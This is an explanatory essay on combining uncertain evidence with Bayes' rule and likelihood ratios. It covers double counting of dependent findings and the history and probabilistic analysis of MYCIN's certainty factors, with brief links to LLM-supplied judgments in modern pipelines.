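# What expert systems teach about combining language model judgments with probability formulas

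## Combining uncertain evidence: odds, likelihood ratios and independence

An expert system is a computer program that reasons about a specialised subject, such as infectious disease or mineral exploration, using knowledge obtained from human experts and mostly written as if-then rules. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere developed these programs in the 1970s, and large companies adopted them in the 1980s. In many of these subjects the evidence is uncertain. A symptom, for example, can suggest a disease without proving it. So the builders asked experts for numbers, such as how strongly a symptom suggests a disease, and wrote formulas to combine them into a conclusion. They relied on experts largely because they had little data. In *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976) attributed the field's dependence on subjective judgment to a shortage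 of statistical samples.

In 2025 and 2026, developers built systems structured much like expert systems, but with numbers supplied by large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text that answer prompts in words or numbers. In these hybrid pipelines, an LLM supplies a probability, weight or rating for each piece of evidence, and a fixed formula combines them. The formula may be Bayes' rule, a weighted vote, a point score or a Bayesian network (a graph that shows which variables depend on which). The arithmetic is the same whether a doctor or an LLM supplied the numbers. What must be true of the judgments for a formula to combine them correctly?

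### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient has a disease. The probability of the disease before any test is the prior, say 20%, and the probability after the test is the posterior.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

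Now suppose that a test comes out positive for 80% of people who have the disease and for 20% of people who do not. Dividing one figure by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a positive result, here 4: the result is four times more probable if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. Bayes' rule in odds form is then a single multiplication:

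posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Lucas and van der Gaag prove the odds form of Bayes' theorem in a few lines in *Introduction to Probability Theory*. They write the theorem for the hypothesis and again for its negation, then divide one by the other. The overall probability of the evidence is the denominator in both, so it cancels. For the patient, 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is even odds, or 50%.

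Lucas and van der Gaag also explain why medical systems work in this direction. Textbooks describe a disease by the signs its sufferers tend to show, so the probability of a sign given the disease is often easier to find than the probability of the disease given the sign.

*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) expresses the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, so it measures a change in belief. When an expert is asked for a probability after one positive result and answers "50%", that answer already includes the 20% prior. It is correct as a posterior probability, but using its odds of 1 as a likelihood ratio would leave the patient at 20% after any number of positive results.

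Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. In base 2, the patient's log-odds start at −2 and rise by 2 for each positive result with a likelihood ratio of 4. Adding up points can therefore be a legitimate way to weigh evidence, provided that the points represent log-likelihood ratios.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

Suppose the patient's file holds three positive readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by all three ratios gives 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, which is a probability of 94%. In base-2 log-odds, the same calculation is −2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 4. The 94% is correct if the readings are independent of each other both among patients who have the condition and among those who don't, but the prior odds and the three ratios don't show whether they are.

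Bayes' rule allows the doctor to treat two readings as one compound piece of evidence. Its likelihood ratio always splits like this, whatever the relation between the readings:

ratio for both readings = ratio for reading 1 × ratio for reading 2 given reading 1

The last term is the probability of the second reading in an ill patient divided by its probability in a healthy one, given the first reading in both cases. It equals the second reading's ordinary likelihood ratio if the two readings are conditionally independent, which means that once the doctor knows whether the patient is ill, the doctor can learn nothing about one reading from the other. This has to hold among both the ill and the healthy. Lucas and van der Gaag mention only independence given the hypothesis when they reach the product formula, while Heckerman gives the full condition of independence given the hypothesis and given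 its negation. If either half fails, the simple product is right only when an error in the numerator happens to cancel an error in the denominator.

The requirement that tests be independent among healthy people is easy to overlook. In an invented example, two tests each catch 80% of the ill, and they miss independently. Among the healthy, a harmless antibody that 20% of people carry sets off both tests, and nothing else sets off either. A positive result on each test has a likelihood ratio of 4, so multiplying the ratios gives 16 for two positives. But an ill patient tests positive twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a healthy one with probability 0.2, so the true ratio is 3.2. Two positives are slightly weaker evidence of illness than one positive with the other result unknown, because only ill patients can get one positive and one negative.

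Suppose the three readings in the file all repeat the result of a single test on one blood sample. Given the first reading, the other two would match it whether or not the patient is ill, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The correct posterior odds are 0.25 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, or a probability of 50%. Multiplying by 4 three times instead gives odds of 16, or about 94%, because it counts one fact three times. Double counting means treating dependent evidence as independent, so that the information it shares is counted more than once.

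Heckerman illustrates the problem of dependent evidence with Max Henrion's example about the Chernobyl disaster. Someone hears on the radio, on television and in a newspaper that thousands of people have died, and becomes much more confident that it is true. They then learn that all three reports came from the same source, which should reduce their confidence. The formula for combining certainty factors, the numbers from −1 to 1 that the medical expert system MYCIN attached to its rules, gives the same total before and after this discovery. Heckerman adds that treating negatively correlated sources as independent causes the opposite error, understating their combined evidence.

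The main reason to assume independence is that the alternative requires a great deal of data. With 20 yes-or-no signs there are over a million possible combinations, and a system that allowed for every kind of dependence would need a probability for each combination under each disease. Under conditional independence it needs only 20 numbers per disease. Lucas and van der Gaag report that the small diagnostic programs of the 1960s made this assumption and performed considerably well, even though it generally did not hold in reality.

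The conditional independence assumption is still in use. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites MoRE-RAG, a retrieval system that combines the scores of several search methods with Bayesian weights. MoRE-RAG's designers derived the weights by assuming that the scores are independent once it is known whether a document is relevant.

### Evidence that partly overlaps

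Most real evidence lies somewhere between three separate tests and three copies of the same test. Human experts' opinions, for example, overlap for reasons listed in Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?*: similar training, much the same data and similar methods. Two experts who share all of these provide more evidence than one expert but less than two independent experts.

How much more? Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, gave a formula for the case in which sources estimate some quantity and their errors are normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve. Suppose that there are k sources, that all their errors have the same variance, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. Averaging k independent estimates divides the error variance by k. With correlation, the variance of the average is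 larger by a factor of 1 + (k−1)ρ, since the shared part of the error does not average out. Set that variance equal to the variance of n independent estimates, solve for n, and the k sources turn out to be worth

n = k / [1 + (k−1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0 this is k, and with ρ = 1 it is 1, which are the two extremes of the patient's file. With ρ = 0.5, three readings are worth 3/2 = 1.5. Each independent reading adds 2 to the log-odds, so the patient moves from −2 to +1. That is odds of 2 and a posterior of about 67%, well short of 94%.

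More readings add little because, as k grows, n approaches 1/ρ, or two independent readings when ρ = 0.5. Two independent positive readings would raise this patient's probability to 80%, so at this correlation no number of positive readings can raise it above 80%.

Measured correlations among human judges are often above 0.5. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year; the average correlation between two judges was 0.60. They cite ranges of 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modelling. These are correlations between judgments, not errors, and judges may agree because they are right. But Broomell and Budescu point out that an older result about judgments, by Robin Hogarth, leads to the same expression for n. In Hogarth's result, a group's average correlates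 with the truth √n times as strongly as a typical member's judgment does. For the thirteen at *Time*, n is about 1.6, so their average correlated with the truth only about 26% more strongly than a typical member's forecast did.

The formula is only approximate for the patient's readings because it assumes normal errors, which a test that comes out positive or negative does not have. Clemen and Winkler considered normal errors a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. Shao and colleagues worked out the exact values for yes-or-no reports that share a noisy source. For three agreeing reports, each correct 65% of the time, the normal formula gives 1.875 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.364 at 0.6, while the exact values are 1.702 and 1.274. In the same model with a correlation of 0.5, the patient's three readings are equivalent to about 1.33 independent readings and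 give a posterior of 61%. The formula is overconfident in all of these cases, but far less so than plain multiplication.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies the same discount to reports from several AI agents that draw on one source. Extra agents help because their individual mistakes in reading the source average out, but the source's own error remains, which limits what any number of agents can establish. The limit is lower if the agents tend to misread the source in the same way. The paper estimates a correlation of about 0.72 between reading errors for a real LLM agent extracting information from a single document.

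All such corrections require knowing ρ, which cannot be worked out from the elicited numbers. An expert can give an accurate likelihood ratio for each of three readings without knowing that they came from one blood sample.

### Calibration and the Brier score

We can't observe a probability directly, so we need many forecasts to check whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, though. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day will be calibrated, but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day.

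The Brier score measures calibration and informativeness together. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it in 1950. In its usual modern form, it is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

- A forecast of 80%, and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- A forecast of 80%, and the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

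The mean of the two is 0.34. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared errors over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice as large. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. Forecasting 30% every time, the frequency of rain over those ten occasions, would have scored 0.42.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. If an event's true probability is b and the forecast is q, the expected score is b(1−b) + (q−b)², where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when q equals b. The score also measures the harm from double counting. Suppose many patients each have one positive result that appears three times in their files, and half of them are ill. A doctor who says 50% scores 0.25 on average. A doctor who multiplies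 the likelihood ratios as if the three entries were independent says 94% and scores 0.44, which is worse than always saying 50% without reading the files.

Yet both doctors might treat the same patients. If the true figure is 67% and double counting inflates it to 94%, "ill" is still the more probable answer. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, proved that a classifier that multiplies probabilities as if every attribute were conditionally independent can pick the best answer even where that assumption fails badly and its probabilities are wrong. They also tested it on 28 data sets against three more sophisticated learning programs. It averaged 79.1% accuracy, against 77.6% for the best of the others, and its success was not due to a lack of dependence in the data. A system can therefore score well on a test that counts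 only correct answers even if its stated probabilities are far too extreme.

Inflating the evidence doesn't affect the choice while all of it points the same way, or while both sides are inflated about equally. It can reverse the choice when only one side is inflated. Suppose the prior odds of illness are even, one positive result with a likelihood ratio of 4 appears three times in the file, and two independent negative results each have a ratio of 1/4. Counting each result once gives odds of 4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/4, or a 20% chance that the patient is ill. Counting the positive result three times gives odds of 4, or 80%, and the doctor treats a patient who is probably healthy.

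## MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN was a program that identified the bacteria causing a severe infection and recommended antibiotics. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s, first for bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and then for meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). Doctors often have to treat such patients before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to give advice on incomplete evidence. The developers wrote its if-then rules with specialists in infectious disease, and the number of rules grew from 200 in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978. Most rules had a certainty factor, which expressed how strongly the "if" part supported the "then" part.

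### Why the developers set probability aside

DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that interpreted chemical data, worked without certainty factors because its rules either applied or did not. The physicians on the MYCIN project, however, would say that a set of observations "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it, as the developers recalled in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of their 1984 book about the project.

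At first the team meant to attach a probability between 0 and 1 to each rule. Bayes' rule, the usual way to combine evidence in medical diagnosis programs, seemed the natural choice. But a Bayesian program would have needed several probabilities for each link between evidence and disease, plus estimates of the costs and benefits of each treatment, and the specialists were not able or willing to be that precise. After many months of reading in statistics and the philosophy of science, Edward Shortliffe, who was writing his doctoral thesis on MYCIN, and his colleague Bruce Buchanan devised their own scheme, which required one number per rule from the expert.

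MYCIN's developers wanted a program that reached good decisions and that doctors could follow. They did not think of certainty factors as a theory of reasoning. When Patrick Suppes, a member of Shortliffe's thesis committee, asked whether they were modelling how expert physicians think or how physicians ought to think, the developers answered that they were doing neither.

Shortliffe himself had doubts about the scheme. In January 1976 he wrote an internal memo that outlined five alternatives and argued for considering one that added prior probabilities, much like the method then under development for PROSPECTOR, a mineral-exploration system. The team never built it because time was short and MYCIN was already making good decisions.

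### From evidence to a conclusion

A certainty factor of 1 means that the evidence proves the conclusion, and a factor of −1 means that the evidence disproves it. One MYCIN rule gives a factor of 0.7 to the conclusion that an organism is a streptococcus if the organism is round, grows in chains, and is gram-positive, meaning that it holds a certain laboratory stain.

To get these numbers, the developers in effect asked the experts how much more strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew the premises. For favourable evidence, the factor is roughly

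(probability after the evidence − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. For a patient whose probability of disease rises from 20% to 50%, that is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. If the probability rises to 50% from only 1%, the factor is 0.49/0.99, or just under 0.5, almost the same as the final probability. This is how the developers justified leaving out priors: when a hypothesis is one of many, its prior is small and hardly affects the result. That is a fair description of the identity of an organism, since MYCIN had 120 on its list. But the program also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, and there one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 50%.

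The original version of MYCIN kept two running totals for each hypothesis, a measure of belief from favourable evidence and a measure of disbelief from unfavourable evidence. The certainty factor was belief minus disbelief.

The premises of a rule are often uncertain. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) works through a rule with three conditions: if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, then it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, with a certainty factor of 0.8. Suppose the three conditions have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Because the conditions are joined by AND, the program takes the lowest certainty, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's factor, so the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. For conditions joined by OR, it takes the highest certainty.

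The same multiplication applies along a chain of rules. If the 0.48 is the input to a rule with a factor of 0.7, the next conclusion gets 0.34. Two more rules with the same factor would lower the certainty to 0.24 and then 0.16.

At 0.16 the program would stop, because it treated any conclusion at or below 0.2 as unknown. MYCIN started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, looked for rules that could establish it, and then tried to establish those rules' conditions, asking the doctor questions along the way. Without the cutoff, faint evidence for a rule's first condition would have led it to ask about the others, even though the rule could contribute very little. The developers also noted that a sick patient shows a little evidence for almost every disease, and they did not want the program to treat all of them. They chose 0.2 by trial and called the value arbitrary in *Major Lessons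 from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book.

### Several rules for one conclusion

When two rules with positive factors X and Y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as

X + Y(1 − X)

so that each new rule removes a fraction Y of whatever doubt is left. The order of the rules makes no difference. Two rules of 0.1 give 0.19, which is just short of the threshold. Two rules of 0.3 give 0.51 and three give 0.66. With ten rules of 0.3, the remaining doubt is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.03, so the conclusion reaches 0.97.

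Ten separate weak clues may well justify a figure of about 0.97, but the formula gives the same figure if all ten rules rest on a single finding, when the right answer is still 0.3. Smaller weights only delay the rise, since 22 rules of 0.1 are enough to pass 0.9. Mitch Model, who was studying certainty factors for use in another system, first pointed out to the developers how quickly the totals approach 1. They accepted that the calculus works only if fairly few rules apply to a conclusion at once. Otherwise, they wrote in 1984, many small pieces of evidence push every hypothesis up to 0.99 and the differences between hypotheses disappear. They could have added a damping factor but never did, because the problem did not become serious for infectious diseases.

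The way an expert divides knowledge into rules can change the answer. Suppose any one of three signs supports a conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.5, and a patient has all three. A single rule that joins the signs with OR gives the conclusion a factor of 0.5. With a separate rule for each sign, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.88 as the rules are applied. MYCIN's rule language did not allow a rule whose main connective was OR, and the developers encouraged experts to split such rules. In effect, this counted each sign as separate evidence, whether or not it was.

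Conflicting evidence caused a problem that the developers did fix. Suppose eight or nine rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 support a hypothesis, so that belief reaches about 0.999. Then one rule with a factor of −0.8 applies. Under the original definition the result is 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199. That is below the threshold, so a single unfavourable rule could wipe out any number of favourable ones. This sometimes led MYCIN to wrong conclusions. Around 1977, Bill van Melle changed the formula for factors of opposite sign to

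(X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)

In the example this gives 0.199/0.2, or 0.995. Factors of 0.55 and −0.5, which nearly balance, give 0.1. The change also let MYCIN store one running total for each hypothesis instead of two.

The revised formula handles eight truly separate rules much better than the original, but it makes double counting more dangerous. If a single finding supports a hypothesis with 0.6 and one unfavourable rule has −0.8, the revised formula gives −0.5, so the hypothesis is probably false. If eight rules repeat that same finding, belief rises to 0.999 and the revised formula gives 0.997. The original formula would have given 0.199, which is inconclusive. It limited how far favourable evidence could outweigh unfavourable evidence, and this gave crude protection against double counting.

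### The 1976 argument over small weights

The developers argued about dependent evidence well before they changed the formula, and they printed their electronic messages in full in the 1984 book. Victor Yu, a physician, was writing the meningitis rules, many of which dealt with slight clinical clues. He gave these rules factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, too small for any one rule to pass MYCIN's threshold but large enough for several to pass it together. He had first adjusted the numbers until they worked with the formula and threshold. After that he kept to a fixed scale and did not change a rule's factor when he disliked the program's answer. Carli Scott, who summarised the team's 26 February meeting, thought that combining weak evidence this way was close to how clinicians collect many small bits of evidence and then decide whether they add up to enough.

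Bill Clancey, a student on the project, objected. He had already shown that changing factors above 0.2 by up to 0.2 did not change which rules succeeded. Below 0.2, small changes decided whether a total crossed the threshold, and nobody had a clear idea of how 0.05 differed from 0.1. His larger worry was that no one can weigh a fact without regard to its context. The formula would add the weights of six of these clues, but a physician who saw them together might find the combination odd and ask why the patient had been given corticosteroids.

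Jan Aikins asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system. Yu replied that the older bacteremia rules were the fragile ones because they followed no common scale. He said a newcomer's rule was likely to make that program malfunction, whereas newcomers to his system could follow his scale. He also said that he had separated the premises because he believed they were independent, and that separate rules covered subtle clinical situations that combined rules would miss.

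On 3 March, Clancey circulated a memo on modularity, the property that an expert can write and weigh a rule without regard to the other rules. The developers counted modularity among MYCIN's main strengths. Clancey's test covered every combination of two or more rules that support the same conclusion and could apply at once. For each combination, the formula must give the same factor that the expert would give to a single rule containing all the premises. For three rules there are four combinations to check, and for ten there are 1,013. Clancey linked this requirement to the condition Shortliffe had stated in his own memo, conditional independence both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

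Clancey admitted that he had read about this condition several times over the past year without appreciating it, until he tried an example about whether to carry an umbrella. He wrote three rules that each seemed reasonable to him. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain supports rain with 0.1, many clouds support it with 0.1, and summer counts against it with −0.9. Then he compared the formula's results with what he would believe himself:

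| Rules that apply | Formula | Clancey's own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and clouds | 0.19 | no figure, but the result seemed acceptable |
| Forecast and summer | −0.8 | 0.21 |
| Clouds and summer | −0.8 | no figure, but the result seemed wrong |
| Forecast, clouds and summer | −0.71 | 0.5 |

When all three premises held, Clancey thought rain was fairly likely, but the formula made it very unlikely. He gave the forecast and the clouds more weight in summer, when he expected neither, than in winter, when both are common. Van Melle's later formula would not have helped, since it gives a certainty factor of −0.88 for the three rules together.

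The formula underestimates the combined strength of the evidence in this example and overestimates that of repeated findings. Both errors come from weighing each piece alone, and both can be fixed by grouping the pieces into one rule. Shortliffe's thesis had already required that "dependent pieces of evidence be grouped into single rather than multiple rules." The expert then gives one factor for the whole group, which accounts for any overlap or interaction. Clancey proposed rewriting his own rules this way, with one rule for forecast and summer and another for all three premises. He concluded that he had been wrong to assume that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular."

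He also suggested a quick way to detect rules that are not modular. If rules B and C have the same factor, combining either with a third rule, A, should give the same result. If the expert thinks A with B deserves a different factor from A with C, the rules are not modular. This check still depends on the expert because the program could not make it.

According to the 1984 retrospective, MYCIN's developers never fully applied Shortliffe's requirement because they wanted overlapping rules. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, so if one is missing from the record, the program can still reach the right conclusion from the other. When both are present, though, nothing in the program prevents it from counting the shared information twice. The developers dealt with this by hand. They looked for overlapping rules as they entered new ones, put dependent evidence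 into single rules where they could, gave general findings small weights and let specific ones add to them, and adjusted the factors of rules that overlapped. They called this solution pragmatic and "not entirely satisfactory."

Adjusting the factors could only be a compromise, because when two findings carry the same information, no single pair of factors is right for every patient. Suppose either finding alone, or both together, should give 0.6. If each rule has a factor of 0.6, a patient with both findings gets 0.84. Lowering each factor to 0.37 gives that patient the correct 0.6, but a patient with only one of the findings on record then gets 0.37.

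### Rounding the weights

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much these rough numbers mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor in the rules to a coarser scale. The finest scale divided the range from 0 to 1 into ten intervals, and the coarsest into two, which left only 0, 0.5 and 1. For each run they checked whether the program's list of likely organisms changed and whether the recommended drugs changed. The drugs changed only in cases where the list of organisms also changed.

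| Intervals | Cases with the same organisms | Cases with the same therapy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

On the coarsest scale, the most common factors in MYCIN's rules, apart from those that expressed certainty, were rounded from 0.8 to 1 and from 0.2 to 0. The program therefore treated strong evidence as proof and ignored weak evidence, yet in seven of the ten cases it recommended the same drugs as it had with the original factors. The developers concluded that the rules did not depend on precise numbers, and that experts needed no more than four or five degrees of strength. Yu had protested in 1976 that the meningitis rules were sensitive to their factors. On this evidence, he was right about the organisms the program identified, at least on the coarser scales, but much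 less so about the treatment it recommended.

However, the test is of little use for judging the effect of dependent evidence. Rounding raises some factors and lowers others, so the errors partly cancel, whereas double counting always pushes the total in the same direction. Clancey and Cooper also kept the same combining function and rules, including any overlaps among the rules.

The way the program used its rules better explains why the overlaps did little harm. Chains of inference were short, and premises often passed on a certainty of 1, so multiplying along the chain changed little. Many conclusions rested on only one rule and did not need the combining function. It mattered only for a few key questions, such as the identity of the organism. For that question, MYCIN sorted the organisms by certainty factor, cut the list at the largest gap, and looked for drugs to cover everything above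 the cut. A single drug covers many organisms, so adding a name to the list or changing its order often left the prescription the same.

The developers acknowledged that if the task had required a single best diagnosis, they would have had reason to doubt that the one with the highest certainty factor was correct. By then, Adams (1976) had analysed the assumptions behind the formula in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of the factors contradicts the functions that combine them.

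### The blinded evaluation

MYCIN's developers tested its advice on real cases three times. In the first two studies, both on bacteremia, specialists approved of about 75% of the advice. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why this figure was hard to interpret. The specialists knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter for that reason. Because specialists often disagree about treatment, it was also unclear what score a human expert would have received.

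The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), compared MYCIN's prescriptions with human ones for ten difficult meningitis cases. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose the cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student recommended treatment from a written summary of each case. None of the people had worked on the project. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

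| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of acceptable (out of 80) | Cases in which most specialists approved (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members (mean) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

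MYCIN scored higher than every faculty member, whose individual scores ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. Its lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80, which is too small to show that the program was better, but the results do show that it performed at about the level of the specialists. Three of the faculty members and the doctors who had treated the patients also covered the treatable organism in every case. The treating doctors usually prescribed two or three drugs, though, and in six cases one drug or none would have been enough.

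The program failed to win a majority in three cases. In each, it recommended penicillin alone, while many specialists wanted two drugs. The disagreement was about how broadly to treat a patient before the laboratory results arrive, which depends on caution as much as on probability.

Certainty factors also mixed how likely a conclusion was with how important it was to act on it. The rule that suggests treating a burned patient for *Pseudomonas* gives that organism extra weight, even though several others could also be responsible, because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. By 1984 the developers thought it better to regard certainty factors as measures of how important it is to act on a conclusion than as degrees of belief. Read this way, the factors cannot be checked for calibration, since a factor of 0.8 does not mean that MYCIN should be right in any particular share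 of cases. A study could test only the treatment MYCIN chose. As with the classifier that multiplies probabilities, a good choice does not show that the numbers behind it were sound.

Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success partly to a knowledge base more detailed than most physicians' knowledge of meningitis, drawn from specialists' experience, hundreds of patient records and the latest journal articles. They also noted that the program never forgot a rare disease once its rules covered it. None of their reasons concerned the formula. In one patient, a week-long headache was a subtle clue to tuberculosis. Another had purpura, purple spots on the skin that helped to identify meningococcal meningitis. If the examining doctor had overlooked the spots, MYCIN would still have recommended treatment for that disease based on the patient's age and spinal fluid. The overlap between rules could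 cause double counting when the record was complete, but here it would have made up for a missing finding.

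## What certainty factors assumed about evidence

MYCIN's developers wanted a method that did not depend on the assumptions of the early Bayesian programs, above all the assumption that findings are independent. Schocken's *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems* describes a common misconception that certainty factors do not require independence and can therefore handle complicated problems that defeat probability theory. J. Barclay Adams had found the problem with this belief in 1976, when he worked out what must be true of the evidence for MYCIN's combining function to give the right answer.

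### Independence inside the combining function

Adams began with the developers' definition. A factor of 0.7 removes 70% of the remaining doubt about a hypothesis h, so it leaves 30%. By Bayes' theorem, the share of doubt that remains after a finding e is

P(not h | e) / P(not h) = P(e | not h) / P(e)

For two findings, the right-hand side becomes P(e₁ and e₂ | not h) / P(e₁ and e₂). If the findings are independent both among people without the disease and in the population as a whole, the numerator and denominator each split into products, and the share of doubt that remains is (1 − X)(1 − Y). The share removed is X + Y(1 − X), which is MYCIN's function for favourable evidence. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* derives the function for unfavourable evidence in a similar way.

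It is strange to assume that two signs of one disease are independent in the whole population, because people who have the disease tend to show both. Adams showed how tightly this assumption restricts the numbers an expert may give. Suppose a disease has a prior of 1 in 11 and a first finding has a factor of 0.7, which raises the probability to 8 in 11. If a second finding is independent of the first, both in the whole population and among people with the disease, its factor must be below 0.04. If its factor were 0.5, the probability of disease given both findings would have to be more than 4, which is impossible. MYCIN did not warn experts who gave one rule a factor of 0.7 and the next a factor of 0.5.

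Adams also found that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90%, its certainty factor is 0.5, because the evidence removes half of the doubt. If the same evidence raises another from 20% to 80%, the factor is 0.75. A program that sorts by certainty factor puts the second hypothesis first, although it is less probable.

### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

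In 1985 David Heckerman found a contradiction between the definition of certainty factors and the function for combining them. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* gives the example of a hypothesis with a prior of 40%, one favourable finding with a factor of 0.7 and one unfavourable finding with a factor of −0.5. Under the definition, if the favourable finding comes first, the probability rises to 82% and then falls to 41%. If the unfavourable finding comes first, the probability falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. The combining function gives the same answer in either order, so it cannot follow from the definition.

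Heckerman dropped the definition and kept the properties the developers wanted. The order and grouping of the evidence should make no difference. A factor of 0 should change nothing, equal and opposite factors should cancel, a factor of 1 should prove a hypothesis, and a factor of −1 should disprove it. The rules should also be modular. He then asked which combinations of prior and posterior probability have all these properties.

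The properties guarantee a scale on which changes in belief add up. On that scale, a change from probability p to q plus a change from q to r must equal the direct change from p to r, so each change is a difference between two positions. If pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, the positions must be log-odds, and the difference between the posterior and prior log-odds is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (LR). A consistent certainty factor is therefore an increasing function of the likelihood ratio, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

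Infinitely many such scales are possible. One of them reproduces MYCIN's revised function exactly:

CF = 1 − 1/LR, if LR is 1 or more

CF = LR − 1, if LR is below 1

The check takes three cases:

- **Two favourable rules.** Here 1 − CF is 1/LR. The function X + Y(1 − X) multiplies the two values of 1 − CF, which gives 1/(LR₁ × LR₂). The result is the factor for the product of the ratios.
- **Two unfavourable rules.** MYCIN's function is X + Y + XY, which multiplies the two values of 1 + CF. Those are the likelihood ratios themselves.
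- **One of each.** With X = 1 − 1/LR₁ and Y = LR₂ − 1, the top of van Melle's formula is LR₂ − 1/LR₁, and the bottom is whichever of LR₂ and 1/LR₁ is larger. If the product of the ratios is above 1, the formula gives 1 − 1/(LR₁ × LR₂). If the product is below 1, it gives LR₁ × LR₂ − 1.

So the "ad hoc" calculus was Bayes' rule under conditional independence, with the prior left out. In the example behind van Melle's revision, a belief of 0.999 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and the contrary rule's −0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 0.2. Their product is 200, which converts back to 0.995, the same value his formula gave.

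The conversion also shows how much a certainty factor leaves open when the prior is unknown:

| Certainty factor | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 20% becomes | A prior of 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 96% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 71% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 56% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 24% | 1.2% |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.2% |

The combining function needs a measure of how much a finding changes belief in a hypothesis. According to Heckerman, early versions of MYCIN instead used questions such as how strongly the expert believed the hypothesis given the evidence, and the answer to that is a posterior probability. In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz and Heckerman (1986) traced the confusion between the two to the developers' remark that a certainty factor is close to the posterior when the prior is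 small. A finding that raises a probability from 1% to 50% has a likelihood ratio of 99, but if the expert reports 0.5, the combining function treats it as a ratio of 2.

This mistake understates the evidence, the opposite of what double counting does. Two independent findings of this strength should take the probability to 99%, but the function gives 0.75. If the second finding repeats the first, the probability should stay at 50%, so 0.75 is too high. An expert who tuned the factors until the output looked right could have unknowingly offset one error with the other.

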